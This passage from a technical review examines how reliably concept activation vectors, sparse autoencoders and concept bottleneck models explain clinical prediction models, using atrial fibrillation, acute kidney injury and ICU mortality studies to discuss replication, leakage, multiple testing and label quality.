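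For each concept, they built vectors at three depths, after the second, third and fourth of the network's four main blocks. They repeated each analysis 200 times. Each time, they sampled up to 300 windows with the concept and 300 without it, fitted a new vector and calculated its TCAV score. They also calculated a score from randomly labelled windows in each repeat. They then compared the 200 concept scores with the 200 random scores using a permutation test, corrected for the nine combinations of concept and depth.

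Eight of the nine results were significant, but with 200 scores on each side, a difference of only about a fifth of a standard deviation is enough to reach significance. As Jennah and colleagues say, the repeats all use the same network and recordings, so they provide no information about other networks.

### Leaving out atrial fibrillation

Irregular timing is a defining feature of AF, so a vector for irregular timing may only separate AF from other rhythms. To check this, Jennah and colleagues rebuilt every vector using only windows without AF, much like leaving out patients with AKI when building an NSAID vector. They then trained four more copies of the network, changing only the starting weights and the order of the training data, and repeated the controlled analysis on each.

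In the table, a plus sign means that moving along the vector tends to raise the predicted probability of AF, and a minus sign means that it tends to lower it. Results in brackets were not significant.

| Concept | Depth | All windows | Without AF windows | Four retrained networks, without AF windows | Published label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular timing | Early | + | + | + + + + | Replicates |
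| Irregular timing | Middle | − | − | − + + (+) | Reversal |
| Irregular timing | Final | − | + | (−) + (−) + | Inconclusive |
| Ectopic beats | Early | + | + | + + + + | Replicates |
| Ectopic beats | Middle | − | − | − + + + | Reversal |
| Ectopic beats | Final | Not significant | + | (−) + + + | Inconclusive |
| Rhythm change | Early | + | + | − − − + | Reversal |
| Rhythm change | Middle | + | (−) | − − − − | Replicates |
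| Rhythm change | Final | − | − | (+) − + + | Reversal |

The control changed three of the nine results. The influence of irregular timing reversed at the final depth, that of ectopic beats became significant there, and that of the rhythm-change concept lost its significance at the middle depth. Jennah and colleagues rightly don't conclude that the controlled version is the correct one. Outside AF, timing may be irregular because of ectopic beats, so the control may have changed what the vector represents as well as removing the AF label from it.

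A result that passed the control was not always stable across retraining. The rhythm-change result at the final depth was strongly negative with and without AF windows, but two of the four retrained networks gave a significant positive result.

### How the study counts replications

Jennah and colleagues treat the original network as the reference. A result replicates only if it is significant and has the same sign in all five networks. It counts as a reversal if it is significant in the reference network and another network gives a significant result with the opposite sign. All other results are inconclusive.

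The rule makes reversals easier to find than replications. Suppose each retrained network agrees with the reference 90% of the time and otherwise gives a significant opposite result. The chance that all four retrained networks agree is 0.9⁴, or 66%, so the rule would label this fairly stable result a reversal about a third of the time. The authors therefore describe the reversals as a warning, not an estimate of how common they are.

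The published counts of three replications, four reversals and two inconclusive results also don't quite follow the rule. The rhythm-change result at the middle depth was not significant in the reference network, so it should count as inconclusive, which leaves only two replications. All four reversals remain if the rule requires two disagreeing networks instead of one. If it requires three, the paper reports that one reversal remains, but its table shows two: ectopic beats at the middle depth and the rhythm-change concept at the early depth.

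Five networks are enough to show that the sign can change, but too few to show that it is stable. Even if all four retrained networks agree with the reference, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as 53% (at 95% confidence). Lowering that limit to 10% would take 29 retrained networks that all agree. Retraining that many is feasible for a small ECG network but would take a lot of computing for a large model of patient records. The study also covers only one network design and one set of 84 recordings, so it can't be used to estimate how often an AKI result would reverse.

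### Unstable measurements or different networks

A reversal could occur because the vector is a poor measurement or because the networks use different information to reach the same accuracy.

There is good evidence that networks trained to predict AKI differ in this way. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) trained a set of recurrent networks on health records, varying the random seed and the type of recurrent unit. It then altered the test records, in one case shifting each patient's history by a fixed number of hours and in another also removing the blood tests not directly relevant to diagnosing AKI. A model that relied only on the patient's physiology should have given much the same predictions after either change.

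Performance fell by different amounts in different networks. Risk estimates changed in two networks that differed only in their random seed, but one network was far more sensitive than the other. The changes that crossed the alert threshold were mostly for different patients and hours in the two networks. The measured sensitivity to a vector for "blood tests ordered at night" could therefore be quite different in each network, and both measurements could be correct.

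The AF results look more like a measurement problem, at least in part. In the original network, moving towards irregular timing at the middle depth lowered the predicted probability of AF, even though the examples included AF windows. Such an accurate detector is unlikely to use irregular timing as evidence against AF. Jennah and colleagues don't report how well their classifiers separated the windows, so weak separation may be one cause.

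Retraining matters most for claims about a type of model or about medicine. If a hospital uses one fixed network, an explanation only has to be right about that network, even if retrained copies give different results. But the hospital would need a new explanation after every update.

### Conditions for accepting a score

Wagner, Mehari and colleagues (2024) had already retrained their models in an earlier ECG audit, *Explaining Deep Learning for ECG Analysis*, although Jennah and colleagues compare their own work with earlier studies that used a single network. Wagner, Mehari and colleagues used 21,799 recordings from 18,869 patients. They trained ten networks of each of two designs and built ten vectors per network, which gave 100 TCAV scores for each combination of design, layer, concept and diagnosis.

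They accepted a result only if it met three conditions:

- the classifier behind the vector was more than 70% accurate;
- the middle half of the scores spanned less than 0.25;
- that middle half did not include 0.5, the chance value.

The accuracy condition alone would exclude the "antibiotics" concept in the AKI model, where its accuracy reached only 61–65%. With the 24-hour window, the NSAID concept would pass in the first layer and fail in the other two.

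The conditions on the scores are more lenient than the rule in the AF study because they exclude the highest and lowest quarters. Two of the ten networks could give the opposite result every time without changing whether the conditions are met. The four AF reversals would probably still fail, since at most three of the five networks had the same sign in any of them.

Three concepts in the audit were criteria cardiologists use for diagnosis. One was a QRS complex (the spike produced when the heart's main chambers contract) longer than 120 milliseconds, which is a sign of left bundle branch block. All three raised the prediction of the matching diagnosis in every layer examined, in both designs. Age over 75 and female sex gave less consistent results. For example, female sex lowered the prediction of one type of heart attack in one design, while in the other its only accepted effect on a disease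 was to raise the prediction of left bundle branch block.

We would expect this pattern if concepts that nearly define the outcome are the easiest to reproduce. Every accurate network has to detect a wide QRS complex, but it does not need the patient's sex. Infection is only one of many causes of AKI, so it may be more like the patient's sex in this respect.

### Disagreement between layers

Changing the layer can alter the result as much as changing the network. Nicolson and colleagues studied this with Elements, a set of artificial images in which they controlled the colour, shape and texture of every object. For the class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" had a positive influence in one layer and a negative one in the next. The classifiers were more than 93% accurate in every layer, so weak separation cannot explain the reversal.

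They measure agreement with a consistency score. If $q$ is the share of a concept's significant layers in which its TCAV score is above the average for random vectors, then

$$S_{\text{consistent}}=\left|2(q-0.5)\right|$$

The score is 1 when all layers agree and 0 when they split evenly. It averaged 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for a selection of classes and concepts in a network trained on photographs. Complete disagreement was rare, but 23% of the scores for Elements and 14% of those for photographs were 0.5 or lower. For the original AF network after the control, the same calculation gives 0.33 for both irregular timing and ectopic beats, and 0 for the rhythm-change concept.

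Nicolson and colleagues prove that two vectors in different layers can have the same effect for every input only if the computation between the layers has a special form, essentially a linear one with an optional repeating part. For example, suppose the computation replaces negative numbers with zero. Raising an activation from 1 to 1.5 raises the output by 0.5, but raising it from −1 to −0.5 has no effect, so no single vector in the later layer can match both effects.

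Calculus gives a further clue to the cause. If each layer feeds only the next, and $J$ is the matrix that converts a small step in the earlier layer into the resulting step in the later one, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla h_1\cdot v_1=\nabla h_2\cdot(Jv_1)$$

A concept vector carried forward from one layer to a later one keeps the same sensitivity for a given input. If vectors fitted separately at the two layers give sensitivities with opposite signs, they must represent partly different things. For a hospital concept, the earlier vector might represent more of the drug entry and the later one more of the approaching kidney injury.

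Consistent scores across layers do not prove that a vector represents its concept either. Nicolson and colleagues examined a melanoma network in which many of the medical concepts had consistent scores, but they still rejected them because the vectors did not seem to represent the concepts. For the presence of a ruler in the photograph, two layers gave scores with opposite signs, and their classifiers' accuracies differed by less than one percentage point, which was too little to show which layer to trust.

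### Entangled concepts

Nicolson and colleagues call a vector entangled when it also responds to a concept other than its label. They trained networks on three versions of Elements. In the first, colour and shape were unrelated; in the second, only triangles could be red; and in the third, red and triangular always occurred together. The "red" and "triangle" vectors became more similar with each version, and in the third they were nearly as similar as repeated vectors for the same concept.

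Linking colour to shape made the scores misleading. When colour and shape were unrelated, only stripes and triangles scored high for the class "striped triangles". When only triangles could be red, red also scored high, although the class does not depend on colour. The network correctly identified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test images, so Nicolson and colleagues think it probably did not use red.

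That argument isn't conclusive. Every red object in those images is a triangle, so a network could use colour as an extra clue without making mistakes. A better test would be to recolour the triangles and check whether the output changes.

Features that exclude each other had opposing vectors, as in the celebrity photographs. For example, the vector for red pointed away from those for blue and green. In hospital data, a vector for one antibiotic may similarly point away from the drugs doctors would otherwise have chosen.

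Nicolson and colleagues recommend building vectors in several layers and comparing the vectors of related concepts to see whether the similarities make sense. For image networks, they also recommend plotting which parts of an image a vector responds to. For the AKI model, the most useful comparisons would be between infection, surgery and AKI itself. The equivalent of the image plot would be a check of whether the vector works equally well early and late in a hospital stay.

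### Adjusting the definition until a concept appears

These choices give an analyst many chances to find the expected result, which is the risk Mincu and colleagues warn of. They used three time windows for the sex concept, three layers and three ways of choosing hours within a window, and they mention two lengths for the list of antibiotics. Applying all these options to the antibiotic concept would give 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 54 versions.

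If each of the 54 versions had an independent 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one would be 94%. The real chance would be lower because the versions share patients, and Mincu and colleagues report that the method of choosing hours made no significant difference. But an analyst who tried all 54 and published the best one would have weak evidence, however small its p-value.

The surest remedy is to fix the comparison group, definition, window and layers before calculating any scores. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) cites psychology, where researchers responded to a wave of unreliable findings by registering their plans in advance. For a hospital concept, the analyst could use chart reviews to improve the definition, since these show whether patients have an infection without revealing whether the model responds to it. The analyst would then calculate the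 sensitivity once, on patients not used in the earlier work.

Corrections for multiple tests help if they cover every test. The Benjamini-Hochberg method, which Jennah and colleagues used, limits the expected share of false findings among those declared significant. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank $k$ out of $m$ with $0.05k/m$. With nine tests, the limits run from 0.0056 to 0.05. The method finds the largest p-value that is within its limit and declares that result significant, along with all those with smaller p-values. The count $m$ must include tests of definitions that the analyst tried and discarded.

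*The Dead Salmons* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis that did not correct for multiple comparisons found brain regions that seemed to respond. The paper runs a similar test on a language model with random weights. Some of the model's activations still correlated with whether a film review was positive, and a simple classifier predicted this better than chance.

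Correction removes the weak correlations, but it doesn't help when a classifier really beats chance on an untrained network. This can happen because random weights still pass on information from the input. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore recommends comparing a trained network with a randomised copy. If an untrained AKI network also separated the antibiotic groups with 65% accuracy, the result would be little evidence of what the trained model had learned.

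Negative controls, which are concepts that should have no effect, provide another check. Goyal and colleagues assigned a dummy concept at random to half of their digit images and measured an effect of 0.003. As a positive control, they used the digit itself as the concept and measured 0.152 out of a possible 0.2. They note that failing such a check suggests the method is wrong, but passing does not prove it right. A random label is also an easier control to pass than a recorded item with no link to the kidneys, because that item may still be more common in very ill patients.

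Finally, the analyst should report failures, because otherwise a reader cannot tell whether three successes came from three attempts or fifty. Mincu and colleagues published their unsuccessful vectors for sex, and the AF study lists all nine results for all five networks.

### Changing the concept itself

None of these checks establishes a causal effect. Sensitivity measures how the output responds to a very small change in one layer's activations, whereas the causal concept effect of Goyal and colleagues compares the output with and without the concept in the input.

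They could measure this exactly when they controlled how the images were made, by recolouring the bars or by pasting an object into pictures of bathrooms and showers. The table compares the true effect on the predicted probability with the TCAV score.

| Concept | Share with the concept in each class | Causal effect | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red bar | 60% / 40% | 0.00 | 0.76 |
| Red bar | 99% / 50% | 0.39 | 0.96 |
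| Red bar | 99% / 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Pasted object | 60% / 40% | 0.13 | 0.72 |
| Pasted object | 99% / 50% | 0.33 | 0.94 |
| Pasted object | 99% / 1% | 0.69 | 1.00 |

The two columns use different units, but a concept with no effect still had a TCAV score of 0.76, slightly higher than that of a concept with an effect of 0.13. A high TCAV score is therefore poor evidence that a concept has a large effect, or any effect.

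Goyal and colleagues also used their generative network both to create two versions of an image from scratch and to edit a given image. When the red bars had a true effect of 0.58, generating both versions gave an estimate of 0.59, but editing gave only 0.30. This is discouraging for medicine, because explaining a prediction for a particular patient requires editing that patient's record.

A five-day stay has about 8.5 million possible entries, and the measured effect of an infection depends on which of them the editor changes. Suppose the predicted risk of AKI is 30%, and the edits have these effects:

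| Edits so far | Predicted risk | Apparent effect of infection |
|---|---|---|
| Normal temperature, pulse and white cell count | 22% | 8 points |
| Also no blood cultures or antibiotics | 15% | 15 points |
| Also creatinine at its level before the infection | 5% | 25 points |

All three answers are defensible, so a report of the effect has to specify which entries changed. The smallest answer is the model's response to the physical signs alone. The largest is closest to the prediction for a patient who had never been infected, because sepsis can damage the kidneys and raise creatinine.

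Editing only part of a record can produce one that no real patient would have. If the editor makes the white cell count normal but leaves a test every four hours, the record still shows that the staff were worried. If the editor removes the infection but leaves the treatment for septic shock, the network receives a combination it was probably not trained on, and its output may mean very little. Goyal and colleagues assume that one concept can change while the others stay fixed, and they note that this may fail when concepts exclude one another. The assumption also fails when one concept includes another, as sepsis includes infection.

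Narrower concepts are easier to change. The underspecification study edited the data directly, shifting hours and removing blood tests, without a concept vector. In the heart recordings, a researcher could even out the spacing between beats without altering their shape and check whether the predicted probability of AF falls. If it did, the negative sign for irregular timing at the middle depth would be an error in the vector rather than a fact about the network.

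## Concepts learned from the model or built into it

Fitting a CAV requires choosing two groups of patients, and most of the problems described so far begin with that choice. Two other approaches don't need the groups. One learns a large set of directions from a model's activations and names them afterwards. The other builds a new model that first estimates named concepts and then bases its prediction on them.

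### How a sparse autoencoder builds a dictionary

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Sainsbury and colleagues fitted SAEs to FlatASCEND, a model with 14.5 million parameters that predicts the next event in a patient's record. Each SAE converts the 384 activations $h$ at one point in the network into 3,072 numbers, keeps the 16 largest and sets the rest to zero:

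$$z=\mathrm{TopK}(W_{enc}h+b_{enc}),\qquad \hat h=b_{dec}+\sum_k z_k d_k$$

Each $d_k$ is a dictionary entry, a unit-length direction, and $z_k$ is how strongly that entry is active. Training without labels adjusts the entries and the other weights to bring the reconstruction $\hat h$ as close as possible to $h$.

Suppose a layer has two activations and the dictionary contains the entries (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activations (1.2, 1.6) equal 1.2 times the first entry plus 1.6 times the second, or twice the third. If only one entry may be active, the SAE has to use the third. Patterns that recur in many patients therefore tend to get their own entries.

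An entry is a direction in the same space as a CAV, but nobody chooses in advance what it represents. The researcher has to infer that from the records in which the entry is most active.

### Entries that respond to many items

FlatASCEND's tokens include drugs, diagnoses and test results, and each test result falls into one of five ranges. The table compares the dictionaries for the model's input and layer 6 on an outpatient dataset of about 19,000 patients.

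| Measure | Input | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Entries that respond to a single token type | 45.7% | 0.5% |
| Average number of token types per entry | 2.9 | 29.9 |
| Entries confined to one category, such as drugs | 85.3% | 4.4% |
| Variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces | 100% | 84.8% |

Sainsbury and colleagues interpret this as a progression from token detectors to clinical concepts. Some layer 6 entries support this interpretation. One combines high troponin, a marker of heart damage, with a high white cell count and electrolyte replacement, and it predicted death better than any other entry. Others are narrower. One responds only to normal sodium results, and another has 84% of its activity on warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting.

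The number of token types an entry responds to is weak evidence that it represents a clinical concept, because an entry can respond to 30 types and still detect a single item. At layer 6, the activations at each token also carry information about earlier tokens. An entry that detects a recent dose of vancomycin could therefore be active at the temperature reading, potassium result and sedative that come next in the record. It would appear to span several categories, but deleting the vancomycin would make it inactive.

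Hospital routines also group items. A laboratory reports sodium, potassium and creatinine from the same blood sample, and patients on ventilators often receive an opioid with a sedative. One layer 6 entry responds to this drug combination, which is a treatment pattern rather than a state of the patient. Another combines high white cell counts with antibiotics, fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. It could represent sepsis or what staff do when they suspect sepsis, the same ambiguity as in the "antibiotics" vector.

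Sainsbury and colleagues don't report results for a copy of FlatASCEND with random weights, so it is unclear how much of the rise from 2.9 to 29.9 token types comes from learning. *ECG-InterpBench* (2026), which compares SAEs on models of heart recordings, cautions that no single measure establishes that an SAE is interpretable.

### Whether the entries recur and matter

Sainsbury and colleagues trained the layer 6 SAE three times, changing only the random seed, and paired entries across the runs. Only 21% of the entries had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with their partners in every comparison. At the input, where many entries simply detect a token, the figure was 42.3%.

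The other 79% may still be meaningful. For example, one run might have a single entry for antibiotics and another run a separate entry for each drug. But if a doctor receives an explanation based on a particular entry, that entry may no longer exist after retraining. Sainsbury and colleagues advise treating individual entries as illustrations.

They also tested whether the entries affect the model's output. Warfarin raises the INR, a measure of how slowly blood clots, and FlatASCEND reproduces this effect when it simulates patients' futures. The researchers removed a set $A$ of entries linked to high INR results and repeated the simulations for 200 patients. In three of the four experiments, they subtracted only the contribution of those entries, or part of it:

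$$h'=h-\sum_{k\in A} z_k d_k$$

Subtraction leaves the rest of the activations intact. The remaining experiment used an edited reconstruction in place of $h$, which also introduces the SAE's errors. Subtraction reduced the noise about 86-fold.

If the entries carry the effect of warfarin, removing them should weaken that effect and give a negative change. The table compares these entries with 10–20 random sets of the same size.

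| Experiment | INR entries | Random sets, average | Random sets, range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 6, edited reconstruction | +0.034 | +0.011 | −0.09 to +0.09 |
| Layer 6, subtraction | −0.010 | +0.037 | −0.01 to +0.04 |
| Layer 9, subtraction | −0.039 | −0.022 | −0.06 to +0.01 |
| Layer 9, scaled subtraction | −0.140 | −0.055 | −0.14 to +0.02 |

No result fell outside the range for random entries. Sainsbury and colleagues point out that the INR entries had a larger effect than the random average in three of the four experiments, but the effect had the wrong sign in one of those, so only the two experiments at layer 9 showed a larger effect in the right direction. The warfarin effect was only about 0.052 in their earlier work, and random entries changed it by about that much in the last experiment. The test also used too few random sets. With ten, the lowest possible p-value is 1 in 11, or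 0.09, even if the INR entries have a larger effect than every random set.

A dictionary can also leave out information that the model encodes. A simple classifier predicted death from the first 48 hours of intensive care stays in MIMIC-IV with an area under the curve of 0.914 using the original activations and 0.836 using the SAE entries. Counting the tokens alone gave 0.864. So a model may encode infection even if the dictionary has no entry for it.

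### Adding time windows and organ systems

A clinical state usually lasts for hours and affects several measurements, but an ordinary SAE does not favour dictionary entries with this structure. In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) built it into the dictionary. They trained models on up to 135 variables from the first 48 hours of intensive care stays to predict death, readmission and a stay of more than seven days.

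Their SAE arranges a model's activations in a grid of hours and variables. Each of its 1,280 entries has up to four time windows and, when it reconstructs the grid, gives weight to only three variables. A window with centre $\mu$ and width $\sigma$ gives hour $t$ the weight

$$g(t)=\exp\left(-\frac{(t-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

With a centre at hour 24 and a width of three hours, the weight is 1 at hour 24, 0.61 at hour 27 and 0.01 at hour 33. After training the dictionary, Yeo and colleagues train a separate selector that picks the windows most relevant to each patient's prediction.

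One of the resulting entries was active in patients with rising urea and creatinine and falling urine output. A language model named it "Acute Kidney Injury with Oliguria" (low urine output). Nobody had to choose a creatinine threshold or a baseline to obtain it.

To test faithfulness, Yeo and colleagues replaced each event that a method ranked among the most important with the same patient's nearest other reading of that variable, then measured how much the prediction changed. A larger change means the method found events the model relies on. The table gives averages over the three tasks and two datasets. TSR, which adjusts gradients for time series, was the best alternative for all five architectures.

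| Model architecture | Temporal Island SAE | TSR | Cluster-TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete transformer | 0.086 | 0.063 | 0.046 |
| The same, pretrained | 0.076 | 0.054 | 0.026 |
| HyMaTE | 0.097 | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| BAT | 0.043 | 0.037 | 0.023 |
| STraTS | 0.016 | 0.071 | 0.022 |

The SAE did best on four of the five architectures. Yeo and colleagues attribute its poor result on STraTS to an averaging step that blurs the differences between variables. The ranking also depends on how the test removes an event. The SAE led on two architectures when they deleted events completely, and on only one when they substituted the variable's median. They prefer to substitute the nearest reading because this produces the most realistic records.

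Cluster-TCAV has little in common with a CAV for infection except the directional derivative. It sorts the activations of individual events into 50 clusters and uses each cluster's centre as a concept vector. It then averages the derivative along that vector over the training patients and assigns this average to every event in the cluster as its importance. It uses no clinical definition or comparison group, so a cluster centre can contain whatever all events have in common. Its low scores are therefore weak evidence about a CAV built from carefully chosen patients.

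### How much of the structure comes from the researchers

Yeo and colleagues assigned every variable to one or two of ten groups, most of them organ systems, and penalised dictionary entries that mixed groups. Removing the penalty lowered the share of entries with at least two variables from the same group from 91.9% to 36.9%, but raised faithfulness on one task from 0.149 to 0.184. The model's representation may therefore follow these groups less closely than the penalised dictionary does.

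The grouping also treats antibiotics as a sign of infection, an assumption that was previously made in choosing patients and is now part of the training objective. The "infection" group contains temperature, white cells and C-reactive protein, but also cefazolin, vancomycin and piperacillin. The objective therefore penalises an entry that combines cefazolin with an anaesthetic but not one that combines it with a fever, even if the model links cefazolin mainly to surgery.

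The structure does make the entries easier to read. When Yeo and colleagues trained a standard SAE on the same model, its ten most important entries for one patient were active in every patient. A language model gave these entries conflicting labels, including "stable vital signs", "tachycardia with hemodynamic instability" and "hypotension requiring vasopressors", apparently describing the example patients it was shown. With a modified selector, the standard SAE was as faithful as the structured one (0.155 against 0.149).

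Retraining the structured dictionary gave entries with an average cosine similarity of 0.724 to their partners, and 77% of pairs shared at least two of their three main variables. These figures are not comparable with the 21% for FlatASCEND because Sainsbury and colleagues compared directions in activation space and counted the entries above a threshold, while Yeo and colleagues compared weights on variables. Two entries can also have the same variables but opposite meanings. In Yeo and colleagues' dictionary, "Severe Metabolic Acidosis" and "Stable Acid–Base Balance" both rely on total carbon dioxide and base excess, but the first goes with a much higher risk of death and the second with a much lower one.

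Checking whether matched entries are active in the same patients is a better guide. The correlation was 0.41, compared with 0.09 for random matches, so the matched entries do agree, but with a lot of variation.

We can avoid this variation by training one dictionary and reusing it. Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026) did this in *Glyph* with models of abdominal CT scans, radiology reports and laboratory results. Of 4,285 entries, 397 were associated with at least one of 141 later diseases. When the researchers applied the same SAEs to other patients, 69.3% of the 4,463 associations recurred in a test group from the first site and 74.3% at a second site. An entry can thus be a stable marker of risk, but it may not represent a disease process. Some of the entries, for example, represented tubes and drains.

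### Naming the entries

A dictionary entry has no name until someone interprets it. Yeo and colleagues used a language model to name the entries, giving it each entry's three main variables, its association with death and up to 20 example episodes. Four experienced hospital clinicians then rated 30 of the names from 1 (completely wrong) to 5 (accurate and meaningful). The clinicians' average ratings ranged from 4.07 to 4.40, and no name received a 1.

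The clinicians saw the same variables and kind of examples as the language model. Their ratings show that the names fit those summaries, but not that the model being explained uses the named state. Agreement between the clinicians was also modest (kappa 0.11–0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement). They often objected to names that gave a specific cause, such as cardiogenic shock, when the variables could not distinguish it from other kinds of shock. A rule that treats any AKI after a painkiller as nephrotoxicity has a similar problem.

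Yeo and colleagues had a language model explain 50 predictions, once from the SAE's named entries and once from single measurements ranked by integrated gradients. A second language model judged which explanation reasoned better in terms of clinical concepts, and it chose the SAE version by 33 to 15, with two ties. When the researchers removed the names and descriptions but kept the variables, time windows and values, the result was 24 to 23, so most of the advantage had come from the names and descriptions.

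In another test, the language model first grouped the single measurements into its own concepts for each patient. The SAE version then lost 39 to 11. A fluent language model can evidently produce a plausible clinical story from either source. The four clinicians also preferred the SAE explanations for their clinical concepts, by 39 to 4 in a majority vote. But 42 of the 50 comparisons were ties on how faithfully each explanation reflected its source.

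Yeo and colleagues reply that the names depend on evidence from many patients, which only a shared dictionary can supply. This is a fair defence of the dictionary, but it does not show that a name is correct. A stricter test would give clinicians only the name and ask them to predict which new patients activate the entry.

### Models that have to predict through concepts

A concept bottleneck model deals with naming before training. It first estimates a list of named concepts from the record and then makes its prediction from those estimates. If $g$ is the first part of the network and $f$ the second, then

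$$\hat c=g(x),\qquad \hat y=f(\hat c)$$

One common way to train both parts together is to minimise

$$L_Y(\hat y,y)+\lambda\sum_j L_j(\hat c_j,c_j)$$

The first term is the error in the prediction, and the second is the error in each concept $c_j$. $\lambda$ sets the weight of the concept errors.

A model with built-in concepts needs a label for every concept in every training patient, whereas a CAV can be fitted with a few hundred examples or fewer. If the infection labels come from antibiotic orders, the model learns to predict antibiotic orders under the name "infection". Proxy labels cause problems earlier and more widely than they do with a CAV, because they influence the training of the whole model.

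In *Self-explaining neural network with concept-based explanations for ICU mortality prediction*, Kumar, Yu and colleagues (2022) trained one network to predict death in intensive care and to produce an explanation from concepts based on expert knowledge. It predicted about as well as a similar network without the explanation, so building in concepts need not reduce accuracy.

Some concept bottleneck models discover concepts from the data, so they don't need concept labels. Brown, Havasi and Doshi-Velez (2024), in *Diverse Concept Proposals for Concept Bottleneck Models*, generate several sets of predictive concepts and let an expert choose the most sensible one. On health records, their method found four of five predefined concepts without supervision. *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (2026) learns typical patterns from the recordings.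 With both methods, as with an SAE, people interpret the concepts after training.

A model trained on accurate labels may still not use a concept as its name suggests. Suppose it estimates the probability of infection as 0.9 in infected patients with failing kidneys and 0.7 in other infected patients. Both estimates are on the correct side of 0.5, but the second part of the network can use the difference between them to detect kidney failure. Researchers call this concept leakage.

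### Labels written by language models

Language models have made it much easier to label every patient. *Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models* (Narain, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that identifies acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), a severe lung condition, in past MIMIC-IV patients. An expert reviewed 1,953 patients and judged that 1,030 had it. Fourteen of the model's concepts came from organ failure scores and earlier lung disease. Llama 3, an open language model, supplied eight more by answering yes-or-no questions about the patients' notes, such as whether the patient had pneumonia.

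In a separate group of 50 patients, the model with these extra concepts found 20 of the 21 ARDS cases, compared with 12 for the version without them. Accuracy rose from 68% to 80%.

Narain and colleagues argue that concepts from notes are less prone to leakage because doctors wrote the notes independently of the study's labels. This is only partly convincing, because the expert assigned those labels after reading notes, radiology reports and heart scans from the same records, and one of the eight concepts is Llama's output on whether the patient had ARDS. The paper's main measure of leakage is the mutual information between the predicted and true diagnoses, which also rises when leakage makes the predictions more accurate.

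Their labelling rule can also multiply errors. They split long notes into chunks and mark a concept as present if Llama answers "yes" for any chunk. If Llama wrongly answers "yes" for 5% of chunks, a patient with four chunks has a 19% chance of a false label. In one case, a false label of cardiac arrest changed a correct diagnosis of ARDS to "no ARDS".

Correcting the label restored the diagnosis. This ability to edit a concept is an advantage of a bottleneck, but a successful edit does not show that the concept has the right meaning. In the version without notes, setting three concepts to their true values corrected 24 of 77 missed cases, while setting them to the training average corrected 26. The researchers edited only patients whom the model had misclassified, so any change large enough to reverse the prediction counted as a success. In the version with notes, however, the true values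 corrected 45 of 55 false alarms, while the averages corrected 10.

In *Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models*, Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2026) also let the language model propose the concepts. It suggested yes-or-no questions, answered them from each patient's notes and kept the ones that best predicted the outcome. After each round, clinicians and data scientists spent about one or two hours reviewing the results and revising the instructions.

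They used this method to predict AKI within seven days of general surgery, with 800 patients who developed it and 800 who did not. All the answers came from anaesthesia notes written before the operation, so neither the injury nor its treatment could influence them. The final model is a logistic regression on ten answers, and its weights give each concept's influence directly, without a CAV or a gradient. A "yes" for infection adds 0.72 to the logit, which multiplies the odds of AKI by about 2.1 if the other answers stay the same.

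What "infection" means still depends on the definition, which changed in every round:

| Round | Infection concept | Area under the curve | In later patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Systemic infection | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| 2 | Sepsis | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| 3 | Active systemic infection, such as sepsis, bacteria in the blood or a need for therapeutic antibiotics | 0.73 | 0.76 |

The team asked for the last change because doctors might disagree on the answers to vague questions. The new definition includes antibiotics, as Mincu and colleagues' rule did, but the word "therapeutic" should exclude preventive doses, which a list of drugs alone cannot do. The other concepts also changed between rounds, so the rise in accuracy was not due to the infection concept alone.

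A second project, on brain injuries in children, showed why the reviews were necessary. The first model had an area under the curve of 0.92, but one of its concepts was whether the note mentioned the Glasgow Coma Scale, a standard score of consciousness. That concept was a feature of the documentation, much like an antibiotic entry detected by a CAV. Another concept was bleeding in the brain, which doctors usually discover from the scan that the model was meant to help them decide whether to order. Some children had arrived from other hospitals with a scan already done. The team removed these patients and reworded the questions, and the area under the curve fell to 0.90.

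The evidence is weakest on the accuracy of the labels. Feng and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT models extracted concepts from medical text very accurately, but warn that accuracy varies between models. Neither their main text nor that of Narain and colleagues compares the language model's answers with a clinician's for the same notes. Such a comparison should report sensitivity and PPV for each concept, as for any other rule, because a model could be excellent at finding pneumonia but poor at finding aspiration. Even this comparison can't reveal conditions that the notes leave out.

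### Where the clinical judgement enters

All three approaches depend on someone deciding what counts as a concept, but they do so at different stages.

| Approach | Main point of judgement | Typical error | Useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAV | The rule for choosing patients, before fitting the vector | The vector represents the defining drug or another difference between the groups | Review charts from both groups and delete the defining item |
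| SAE | The name of each entry, after training the dictionary | A disease name for a hospital routine | Predict from the name which new patients activate the entry |
| Concept bottleneck | The labels, before or during training | The model learns the labeller's mistakes or hides other information in a concept | Compare the labels with clinicians' answers and test edits on all patients |

The approaches are also useful for different purposes. A hospital that already uses an AKI model cannot find out whether that model responds to infection by building a bottleneck, because the bottleneck would be a different model. An SAE can be fitted to the existing model, but its dictionary may have no entry for infection, or several that each cover part of it. A CAV can be used to test this directly if the two groups are good enough. If the hospital has not yet chosen a model, a bottleneck with well-checked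 labels may be the better option, because the hospital can inspect how the concepts affect the prediction.

An SAE could also help check a CAV. The researcher would run the "antibiotics" group and its comparison group through the same dictionary and rank the entries by how much their average activity differs between the groups. As with a classifier trained on the record itself, the top entries would suggest what the vector represents. After correcting for 3,072 tests, the researcher could use the ranking to spot a poor comparison group before calculating any sensitivities.
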